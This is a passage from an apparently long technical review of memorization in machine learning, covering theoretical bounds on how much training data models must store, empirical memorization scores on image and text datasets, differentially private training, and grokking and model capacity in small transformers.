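| 2 | 5,000 | 625 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 156 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 39 |

Only the decline within each column is meaningful. The values fall by a factor of 4 in the first task and 64 in the second. The numbers in the last column are not guaranteed minimums, because the exact bound subtracts a term on the order of $\sqrt d\log d$, which is about 1,000 here.

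The totals cover all the examples of a kind, so the requirement per example falls even faster. In the bell-curve task with four examples, an economical algorithm needs about 2,500 bits in total, or at most 625 per example on average, compared with 10,000 for a singleton. In a third task, where each member is a noisy copy of a string of bits, the need for excess almost disappears after somewhat more than $\sqrt d\log d$ examples, because a majority vote at each position then recovers the original string almost perfectly. Nobody has shown whether the minimum for the bell-curve task still follows $d/n$ with that many examples.

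These results concern what an algorithm needs to store, and an inefficient one may store more than that. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, keeps every training example, however many it gets. The results are also consistent with the finding that language models are more likely to reproduce a passage when the training data contains more copies of it. Exact copies don't count as new examples of a kind, because they don't show which details vary.

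Even if each example needs less storage, the total for a dataset can remain large. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds and about 14 million training examples. Only about 14 examples will be singletons, so the original theorem implies almost nothing. Feldman and colleagues prove that the minimum storage for each kind adds up across kinds. Ignoring constants, their result gives about 700 bits per kind when $d$ is 10,000, for a total of 700 million bits. They describe this total as proportional to the size of the dataset up to logarithmic factors, but at this scale those factors reduce it to about half a percent of the data.

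### Revealing which examples were used

A total in bits doesn't show how many examples a model has memorized, since 10,000 bits could be one example in full or a single bit about each of 10,000 examples. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) use *conditional mutual information*, which is closer to a count. It is defined by drawing $n$ pairs of examples and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training set. The measure is the number of bits that the trained model reveals about the coin tosses to someone who has all the pairs. One memorized example contributes at most one bit, however long it is.

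They study *stochastic convex optimization*, in which an algorithm chooses weights to minimize an average loss that is a convex function of the weights, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. In their main problem, each example is an unlabeled list of $d$ numbers, all either $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, and there are no rare kinds of example. The loss is the negative of the weighted sum of these numbers, and the weight vector can have length at most 1. The best weights point in the direction of the average example.

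Attias and colleagues proved that any algorithm that always gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss must, for some data distribution, reveal on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits about the coin tosses. Learning the task that accurately also takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so an algorithm that uses no more data than it needs must reveal a constant fraction of it. When the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a certain amount everywhere, both numbers drop to the order of $1/\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 requires 400 examples in the first case and 20 in the second.

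The leak comes from the high number of dimensions, which must be at least on the order of $n^2\log n$ for $n$ training examples, or about a million for 400. Accurate weights must line up with the true average, but the algorithm can estimate that average only from its sample, so the weights also line up slightly with the training examples. In a million dimensions, a fresh example hardly lines up with the weights, so even a slight alignment is detectable. Attias and colleagues use this to construct an adversary that correctly identifies on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ training examples and almost never mistakes a fresh example for one.

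An algorithm with more data than it needs can use a random subset and ignore the rest, so the number of examples it reveals doesn't have to grow with the dataset.

### A compressed model that hides its training data

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, conclude that memorization isn't necessary for good generalization in such problems. They take the weights from any algorithm for the same linear problem, project them onto a much smaller number of random directions, add noise, and convert the result back to full-size weights. No adversary can then reliably identify a constant fraction of the training examples, because any adversary that identifies that many with some probability must also mistake fresh examples for training data with at least the same probability.

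However, "good generalization" in their main theorem means only that the gap between training and test error stays close to that of the original model. This doesn't guarantee a low error on new data. A model whose weights are all zero has learned nothing, but its gap is zero.

A further theorem in their appendix covers the error on new data, but its compression method can depend on the data distribution. That is a large concession, because someone who knew the distribution could write down good weights without using any training data. Attias and colleagues require the same algorithm to work for every distribution.

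Sefidgaran and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible. The theorem from Attias and colleagues assumes that the weight vector has length at most 1, whereas the squared length of the compressed vector grows at least as fast as $n^3$. Nearly all of that length is random error, which hides the training examples. Because the loss is linear and the compressed weights equal the original ones on average, the error should barely change the average loss on new data in this problem, although the main theorem doesn't state this.

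The trick stops working if long weights increase the loss. Attias and colleagues extend their lower bound to weights of any length by changing the loss to penalize weights outside the permitted region. In their strongly convex problem, the excess error is half the squared distance between the weights and the average example, so weights with a squared length of $n^3$ would be useless.

The construction also has no bearing on long-tailed classification. Sefidgaran and colleagues mention Brown's setting only in a footnote, where they note that it measures memorization differently. The lower bound for the bell-curve task applies to any algorithm, so even a compressed model must hold the excess bits if it classifies well from one example.

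### Where accuracy starts to require memorization

In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) locate the point at which accurate algorithms for convex problems must reveal their data. They compare ordinary algorithms with *differentially private* ones, whose output depends so little on any single example that even someone who knew all the others could not reliably identify it.

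With ordinary Euclidean distances, the lowest error achievable from $n$ examples on the hardest problems is on the order of $1/\sqrt n$. In $d$ dimensions, differential privacy at a fixed level adds an error on the order of $\sqrt d/n$. With 10,000 examples and a million dimensions, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1. An algorithm can achieve an error somewhat above 0.1 without revealing any example. If its error $\alpha$ is lower than the private error by more than a logarithmic factor, an adversary can, on some problems, identify on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ training examples. At an error of 0.02, that is about 2,500 of the 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

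When there are no more dimensions than examples, privacy adds no more error than every algorithm has anyway. An algorithm can then get within a constant factor of the lowest possible error without revealing its data, though removing that last factor may require revealing some. So the result from Attias and colleagues applies when dimensions far outnumber examples and the error is close to the lowest possible.

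Even then, the model doesn't have to store the examples in full. Voitovych and colleagues point out that an algorithm for these problems can round its weights until they hold far fewer bits than the training set. An adversary may still be able to tell which examples the algorithm used, but the kind of memorization Brown and colleagues described doesn't arise.

Classification has no such sharp boundary. One example is the class of rules that label a number by whether it exceeds some cut-off. No differentially private algorithm can learn this class in general, yet an accurate algorithm needs to reveal only a small, fixed number of its training examples. More generally, Voitovych and colleagues show that the number of identifiable examples need not exceed the order of $v\log^2 n$, where $v$ is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible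 way. For cut-offs, $v$ is 1.

This limit is useful only if $v$ is much smaller than the training set. In Feldman's example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, a class of rules that allows any label for any kind has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. The limit is then larger than the training set, so it doesn't rule out memorizing all of it.

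## Do real networks gain from the rare examples they memorize?

Feldman's theorem quantifies how much each rare example that an algorithm fails to fit adds to its error, but it relies on an idealized model of the data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of networks on standard image datasets to find out what real networks gain from memorizing rare examples.

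### Scoring every example at once

Computing memorization scores directly, by removing one example at a time and retraining, would take millions of training runs for a training set of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 percent of the training set. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, so any given photograph was in the training data of about 1,400 networks and absent from that of the other 600. The estimated score of example $i$ is

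$$\widehat{\operatorname{mem}}_i=\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin I_k],$$

where $h_k$ is the $k$-th network and $I_k$ is the set of examples it trained on. The same 2,000 networks give a score for every example. They also give the *influence* of a training photograph on a test photograph, which is how much likelier a network is to label the test photograph correctly if it trained on the other one. By the paper's error bound, a score from 2,000 networks is typically off by no more than about 0.05.

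Training on 70 percent of the data changes the scores slightly. A mislabelled photograph with one identical copy has an exact score near zero, but the copy is missing from 30 percent of these training sets, so the score rises to about 0.3.

Feldman and Zhang tried to save compute by training one network on all of CIFAR-100 and retraining only its last layer on random subsets. This failed, because only 38 photographs scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 of 50,000 when they retrained whole networks. They conclude that most memorization happens before the last layer.

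### What the memorized photographs were worth

About 32 percent of ImageNet's training photographs scored 0.3 or more. On inspection, the high-scoring photographs were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32 percent and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6 points.

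On the traditional view, a group with so many odd and mislabelled photographs should help accuracy less than a random one, so the direction of the result favours Feldman. But 0.8 points is a small margin for some 410,000 photographs, and removing photographs doesn't isolate the effect of memorization. About a third of the random set also had high scores, which narrows the gap. On the other hand, deleting a photograph also removes any general features the network would have learned from it, so memorization can't account for all of the 3.4 points.

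The theory also predicts, more specifically, that memorizing an example of a rare kind should help with new examples of that kind and little else. To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a training image with a score of at least 0.25 had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. They repeated the search on CIFAR-100 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

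| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, as expected if many rare kinds have only one training example. Simply adding up the influences on ImageNet gives between 0.5 and 2 percentage points of test accuracy.

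On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also removed the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2 percent of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Nearly all of that loss, 2.38 of the 2.54 points, came from the 888 test images in the pairs, which look like the removed training images. Accuracy on those test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent.

However, pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are accidents of how the datasets were put together. More than 80 percent of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar subjects in separate photographs, but each of them adds less to the measured accuracy than a near-duplicate does.

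Becker and colleagues tested how much duplicates matter by using a version of CIFAR-100 with new photographs in place of the duplicated test images. Their method of suppressing memorization did less damage on this version than on the original, so part of the apparent benefit of memorization on CIFAR-100 is an artefact of the duplicates.

They also question whether Feldman's score measures memorization. Their own measure is how often a network can recover an image's arbitrary extra label. It was stable across repeated experiments (a correlation of about 0.9) but barely correlated with the Feldman scores (0.08). In their view, the Feldman score shows how unusual an example is, because it depends on whether the rest of the training set is enough to predict the label.

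This is a fair description of the score, but it does little to weaken the long-tail theory. A network may store enough detail to identify an ordinary photograph of a cat without needing that detail to label it a cat. Feldman's argument concerns only labels that the network couldn't have predicted without memorizing them. But the low correlation means that suppressing one kind of memorization isn't a clean test of the other. In Becker's experiment on a version of ImageNet with rare classes, networks failed to learn any class with fewer than about 80 training photographs, so the method probably suppresses much more than memorization of singletons.

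### The same test on text

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) repeated the removal test on three text tasks with a small language model. One task, SST-2, was to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Removing the 30 percent of training sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30 percent. Removing the most memorized examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal did on the other two tasks, which were to sort questions and answers by topic and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

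Zheng and Jiang found that the most memorized negative reviews were unusual in how many positive phrases they contained. In an average negative review, 23 percent of the phrases were positive. The share was 36 percent in the most memorized tenth and 15 percent in the least memorized tenth. One highly memorized review praises a film's "tremendous promise" before complaining about its clichés. The words that contributed most to the memorization scores often pointed to the wrong label.

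The evidence is weaker than for images. The margin over random removal is about 13 of the 1,821 sentences in the SST-2 test set. Zheng and Jiang also avoided retraining when they estimated the scores. They used *influence functions*, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to predict what would happen if an example counted slightly less. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, warn that this approximation gets worse in deep networks. But the removal test used real retraining, so errors in the scores would more likely hide a difference than create one.

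### When stored exceptions hide a missing rule

Memorized exceptions can also stop a network from learning the right rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that must distinguish cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, but in the test photographs each animal appears equally often on grass and on sand.

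Suppose 900 of 1,000 training photographs show an animal against its usual background. A network that relies on the background, which is easier to learn than the animal's shape, gets those 900 right but must still fit the other 100. If the photographs contained nothing but an animal and a background, the network could fit the other 100 only by using the animal, and it would learn the right rule. But real photographs also contain incidental details, such as a particular cloud or fence post, which the network can use to memorize the 100 exceptions one by one. The training loss is then close to zero, so gradient descent barely changes the network further, and it keeps relying on the background.

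Bayat and colleagues simulated both cases with a misleading cue that matched the label 90 percent of the time, and the network learned the right rule only when there were no incidental details. They also proved that if the data have enough incidental details and the misleading cue is strong enough, a trained linear model gets every training example right but labels nearly every new one by the cue alone.

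One proposed training method makes the background less useful. Two networks each train on half of the data and then label the half they haven't seen. They tend to get the usual photographs right and the exceptions wrong. When the final network trains, the method combines its outputs with these predictions before calculating the loss. A cow on grass then produces little loss, because the prediction from the background is already right. A cow on sand produces a large loss until the final network outweighs the wrong prediction.

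On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the new method raised the lowest group accuracy from 72.6 to 88.1 percent. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it raised the lowest group accuracy from 47.2 to 90.5 percent. Average accuracy fell by about 7 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. In these comparisons, the researchers could use group labels to choose the final model. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave photographs with unusual backgrounds higher memorization scores than the rest, and the new method made the scores lower and more even.

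This result and the theorem are both consistent with Feldman's argument. He assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data, but here the link between background and animal no longer holds at test time. He also assumes that the rest of the data can't reveal a rare example's label, but a network can learn to recognise a cow on sand from other pictures of cows. Memorization does harm here because it replaces a rule that the network could have learned. So a high memorization score for an example doesn't prove that the network needed to memorize it.

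Whether memorization displaces the rule can depend on how much incidental detail the inputs contain. In another experiment by Bayat and colleagues, models had to fit a curve to noisy points. With a little incidental detail, the model learned the true curve and used the detail to store the noise, which did no harm. With ten times as much, it relied on the detail and learned the curve only partly. With none, it could fit the noise only by bending the curve, and it predicted new points poorly.

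### Putting stored items to new use

In the cases so far, a memorized example helps because it resembles a new one. Zhou and colleagues showed that networks could add the values of rare characters that each appeared only once in training. They also proved that memorized items can help with combinations that resemble nothing in the training data.

Their theorem covers a linear model in which every feature has a fixed value and each example's label is the sum of its features' values plus noise. A few features are common and most are rare. The proof relies on few examples containing more than one rare feature. Examples with only common features determine the values of those features. If another example has common features worth 2 and 5, one rare feature, and the label 10, the rare feature must be worth 3. The model can learn this value from one example and use it in any later sum, but an error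 in that example's label would carry over into each of those sums. For a sum of $t$ rare features that each appeared once in training, the expected squared error is at most about $\sigma^2t$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise.

In another of their experiments, networks learned to add three handwritten digits from training data in which 9 was rare, and were then tested on 9s in handwriting absent from training. Networks that processed each digit separately again did much better than one that mixed the images from the start, even though most of the combinations were new.

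Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a different kind of reuse in language models. They invented facts such as "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" and trained a model on them with a meaningless symbol in place of the relationship, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then trained it on a subset of the same facts in ordinary English. The model could then answer English questions about the remaining facts, which had appeared in its training only with the symbol. It could also answer in other languages.

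More thorough memorization led to better answers. The table covers 100 invented facts about authors. It shows the accuracy on new wordings after different amounts of rote training, each followed by one pass over 50 of the facts in English.

| Passes over the facts during rote training | Accuracy with the symbol | Accuracy on new English wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
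| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

After 10 or 20 passes, a single fact in a single English wording, repeated eight times, was enough to reach about 75 percent.

The model generalized only to new wordings of facts it had memorized. It still had to retrieve "Cody Ross" from storage, so the result is evidence about fact recall and not about procedures. When the task required more than retrieval, the gains were smaller. After training on some reversed examples, the model answered 26 percent of questions that reversed a stored relationship, such as naming the child from the mother. When a question required two stored facts, 20 passes of rote training on the first fact raised accuracy from 14 to 36 percent, but 15 passes made no difference. The model used memorized facts much less reliably than facts written into the question, which let it score 100 percent on the reversal task and 95 percent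 on the two-fact task.

### Limiting what one example can teach

Differential privacy offers another test of the theory, because it limits how much any one example can change the trained model. Let $S$ and $S'$ be training sets that differ in one example. An algorithm $A$ is differentially private with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta.$$

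A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stricter guarantee, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. At each step of gradient descent, the usual method calculates every example's contribution separately, shrinks any contribution above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.

With $\varepsilon=2$, one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. If a model would otherwise give a certain name with a probability of 1 in 10,000, one training example could raise that to at most about 1 in 1,350. Four examples with the same fact could raise it by a factor of up to $e^8$, to about 30 percent. If the long-tail theory is right, private training should therefore do the most damage to whatever appears only once or a few times.

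Feldman and Zhang made this prediction for under-represented groups, and cited a 2019 study which had already found that differential privacy reduced accuracy disproportionately for such groups. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) has since applied private training to a language model, a Google model with a billion weights trained privately from the start with $\varepsilon=2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Given the first fifty tokens of about a million training passages, the model never reproduced the next fifty, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of the continuations. Private training also greatly reduced accuracy, leaving the model roughly level with non-private models from five years earlier.

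| Test | VaultGemma (private) | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Questions about social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |

Scores dropped most on trivia and least on social common sense, as one would expect if memorization helps more with rare content. But VaultGemma also did much worse at choosing plausible continuations, which hardly depends on rare facts. The noise evidently interferes with learning in general, so the total drop doesn't measure the value of memorization. Gemma 3 was also trained on different data, which makes the comparison less exact.

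In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A model trained with differential privacy learned a fact only after several repetitions, and under stricter privacy settings it did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tried.

They also gave an older language model further training on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, had it write articles from their titles, and checked its claims against the originals. For articles on recent AI products, which could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data, ordinary training raised the share of supported claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. Private training reached 33.8 percent with $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6 percent with $\varepsilon=8$, so most or all of the gain disappeared. For science articles, whose subjects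 often appeared in the earlier training data, private training kept more than a third of a 4-point gain. The differences are small, and the one for AI articles with $\varepsilon=16$ was not statistically significant. The private models also made false claims about what they had failed to learn, rather than just leaving it out.

With $\varepsilon=16$, the formal guarantee would let a single example multiply a probability by almost nine million, yet the model learned little from its rare facts. The obstacle must therefore be the shrinking and the noise, not the guarantee itself. A better private training method could perhaps recover some of the loss at the same level of privacy.

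Both studies of language models concern rare facts. They make it plausible that accuracy still falls more for rare groups of people, but neither compares accuracy across groups. Li and colleagues argue that privacy methods designed to suppress noisy examples also discard valid but unusual ones, which matter for fairness. Standard private training applies the same limit to every example, whether its label is right or wrong.

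## How does a small network hold a rule and a list of exceptions at once?

In the experiments on photographs, text and private training, researchers infer what a network has stored from changes in its accuracy. For one simple task, researchers have read the rule directly from a network's weights and watched that rule replace a memorized table.

The task is *modular addition*, which works like counting around a dial. If the dial has 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, then 100 + 50 comes to 37, because the count returns to 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 *epochs* (passes over the training set), when it rose to nearly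 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

### Addition by rotation

Positions on a dial correspond to angles, so you can add two numbers by adding their angles. The trained network does this, although angles are not built into its design. Its first layer of weights turns each number $a$ into pairs of values $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The *frequency* $k$ is how many times the 113 positions wrap around the circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

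The attention and MLP layers then combine the values for the two numbers according to standard trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

This gives the angle of the sum. Finally, the output weights give every candidate answer $c$ a score, roughly a weighted total of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. For the right answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1, the highest possible value.

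A dial with seven positions is small enough to work through by hand. On it, 3 + 6 = 2. At frequency 1, each step is 51.4 degrees, so 3 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and 6 has a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of −0.78. The first identity gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of position 2. The seven candidates score as follows.

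| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

At frequency 1 alone, the answer 2 already scores highest, but the answers 1 and 3 come fairly close. Those two score badly at frequency 2, so the total separates the right answer more clearly. This matters much more on the dial with 113 positions, where the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998.

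Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they replaced its scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the discarded part had been slightly harmful. The output weights use only ten directions in the MLP layer's activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

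### The rule forms before accuracy jumps

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the rule was already there at earlier stages of training. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it is low if the rule works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when only those five are removed. It is low if the network can still answer from memory, because a table of memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies and losing five should barely affect it.

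During the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell with the training loss, which means the network was memorizing. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed almost flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose because the network increasingly relied on the rule for sums it had already memorized. Test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the weights shrank sharply and the remaining memorized answers disappeared.

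So the sudden change in accuracy came from a gradual change in the weights. However, both measures require knowledge of the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes grokking as the setting where such measures have been demonstrated most completely. It also notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump in accuracy would come.

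### Why weight decay favours the rule

A network that answers every training sum correctly has little to gain from correcting errors, so something else must favour the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this is weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The ordinary loss still falls when the network gives right answers higher scores, which takes larger weights, while the penalty pushes the weights down. Gradient descent therefore strengthens whichever circuit produces high scores from small weights. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit *efficient*.

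A table needs a new entry for every additional training sum, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A rule already covers the new sums, so its efficiency stays the same. The table should be more efficient for a tiny training set, and the rule should be more efficient above some critical size.

To test this, Varma and colleagues measured the two kinds of circuit separately. They measured memorization in networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized. For the rule, they used networks trained on large training sets, after checking that the trigonometric circuit produced over 95 percent of the output. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but the networks that had learned the rule did not.

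The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition and trained them further on a small subset of the sums they had already seen. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, because a memorized table now needed smaller weights than the rule did. They call this *ungrokking*. As predicted, the threshold didn't depend on the strength of weight decay, since changing it alters the penalty on both circuits alike.

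The two circuits can be evenly matched close to the critical size. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six finished with middling test accuracy, such as 83 percent. Many others stayed in that middle range for millions of epochs before they learned the rule completely.

Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than the table, and the theory doesn't explain why it does. More seriously, other researchers have observed grokking without any weight decay. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization, but those cases show that the explanation is incomplete. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias toward efficient circuits.

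### How much can a network store?

A network might also stop using its table because the table would exceed the network's *capacity*, the most information it can store.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, divide a model's information about its training data into knowledge of the source, which they count as generalization, and excess memorization, which they call "unintended". The standard definition of excess memorization averages over many possible datasets and models, but in practice there is usually only one of each. They therefore measure it by compression. A model that gives a text the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a reference model that represents the source, and $p$ is the probability from the trained model, the excess memorization of a text $x$ is

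$$\log_2\frac{\max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 30, the trained model holds 70 bits of excess information about it. It holds none if it does no better than the reference model. The trained model may hold very little excess information about a long number such as the value of 2¹⁰⁰, because a reference model that can calculate would also give that number a high probability.

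To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalize from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

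Models trained on real text also memorized until they reached capacity. Their loss on new text rose as the dataset's size approached that capacity, then fell as the dataset grew beyond it, a pattern known as *double descent*. Excess memorization also fell with these larger datasets. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalization.

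The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter isn't universal, because it measures how much a particular training procedure stored in the weights. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used a similar method with a very different training procedure and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter.

| | Morris and colleagues | Song and Ye |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | about 3.6 | about 0.785 |
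| Parameters | 100,000 to 20 million | about 5,500 to 21,000 |
| What the model has to predict | every token in a 64-token sequence | one label after four tokens |
| Length of training | 1 million steps | fewer than 100,000 steps |

Song and Ye also used strong weight decay and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and both discourage memorization. Their models had to identify each example from four random tokens to retrieve less than 7 bits, whereas each sequence in the other experiment contained 704 bits. These differences probably explain most of the gap, but neither paper measures their effects separately.

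Lack of room can't explain why Nanda's network lost its table of memorized answers, even at the lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter. Going by its dimensions, the network had about 227,000 parameters, enough for roughly 178,000 bits. The answers to its 3,830 training sums amount to about 26,000 bits, so it had room for almost seven such tables.

### A race between the table and the rule

Varma's theory concerns which circuit the network ends up using, while Song and Ye studied which one comes first and how that depends on model size. Their main task was modular division. On a dial with seven positions, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which wraps around to 3. They used dials with a prime number of positions and trained each model on half of the possible divisions. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which at 0.785 bits per parameter would fill a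 model with 55,000 parameters.

Many models with more than enough capacity to hold the table learned the rule without first memorizing the answers, so that capacity alone was not enough to cause grokking. For several primes, including 113, the smallest models that reached near-perfect accuracy had slightly fewer parameters than the table would have required, which suggests that they had found a more compact solution.

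Song and Ye explain this by comparing two training times. The memorization time is how many epochs a model takes to fit as many random labels as there are training examples. The generalization time is how many it takes to reach 99 percent accuracy on division problems left out of training. Both times are shorter in larger models, but memorization time shrinks more. A fairly small model therefore learns the rule before it can memorize the examples, while a larger one memorizes them first and generalizes later, which is called grokking.

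The experiments covered ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten runs for each model size. A size counted as grokking consistently if all ten runs showed a delay. The size at which the two times crossed predicted almost perfectly how the primes ranked by the onset of consistent grokking (a rank correlation of 0.988), but the onset typically came at about 32 percent fewer parameters than the crossing. The measured generalization time also includes any memorizing the model does along the way, so the two times aren't fully independent.

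For a prime $p$ and a model with $P$ parameters, Song and Ye fitted these formulas to the average times:

$$T_{\text{gen}}\approx 8.02\times10^8\;p^{-0.452}\,P^{-1.11},\qquad T_{\text{mem}}\approx 2.94\,e^{15.5f},$$

where $f$ is the size of the table in bits divided by the model's capacity. For the prime 113, they give roughly the following times.

| Parameters | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize | Which comes first |
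|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 | the rule |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 | the table |
| 1 million | 7 | 21 | the table |
| 10 million | 3.2 | 1.6 | the rule |

In the formulas, the generalization time keeps shrinking as the model grows, but the memorization time can't fall below about three epochs. Grokking should therefore occur only in a band of model sizes. A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorize, so the band gets narrower. At a prime of about 168 (95 percent interval 149 to 193), it shrinks to a single size of roughly 1.8 million parameters. For larger primes, no model of any size should grok consistently.

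When Song and Ye trained models on larger primes, they found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, all above 168. No model size they tried grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199, but 30 of the 190 runs at 199 still showed the delay that marks grokking.

The test also depends on the definition of consistent grokking. With five runs per size instead of ten, one of the sizes at 199 would have passed. A delay of a single epoch counted, whereas Nanda's network took thousands of epochs to go from memorization to the rule. The results fit the predicted narrowing of the band, but they are weak evidence for a sharp boundary.

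### When the exceptions have to stay

In ordinary modular addition, a network can discard its memorized answers because the rule covers every case. Many real tasks, however, have exceptions that must be memorized. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", for example, but that rule alone produces "goed" instead of "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) turns this mix of rule and exceptions into a problem simple enough to solve mathematically.

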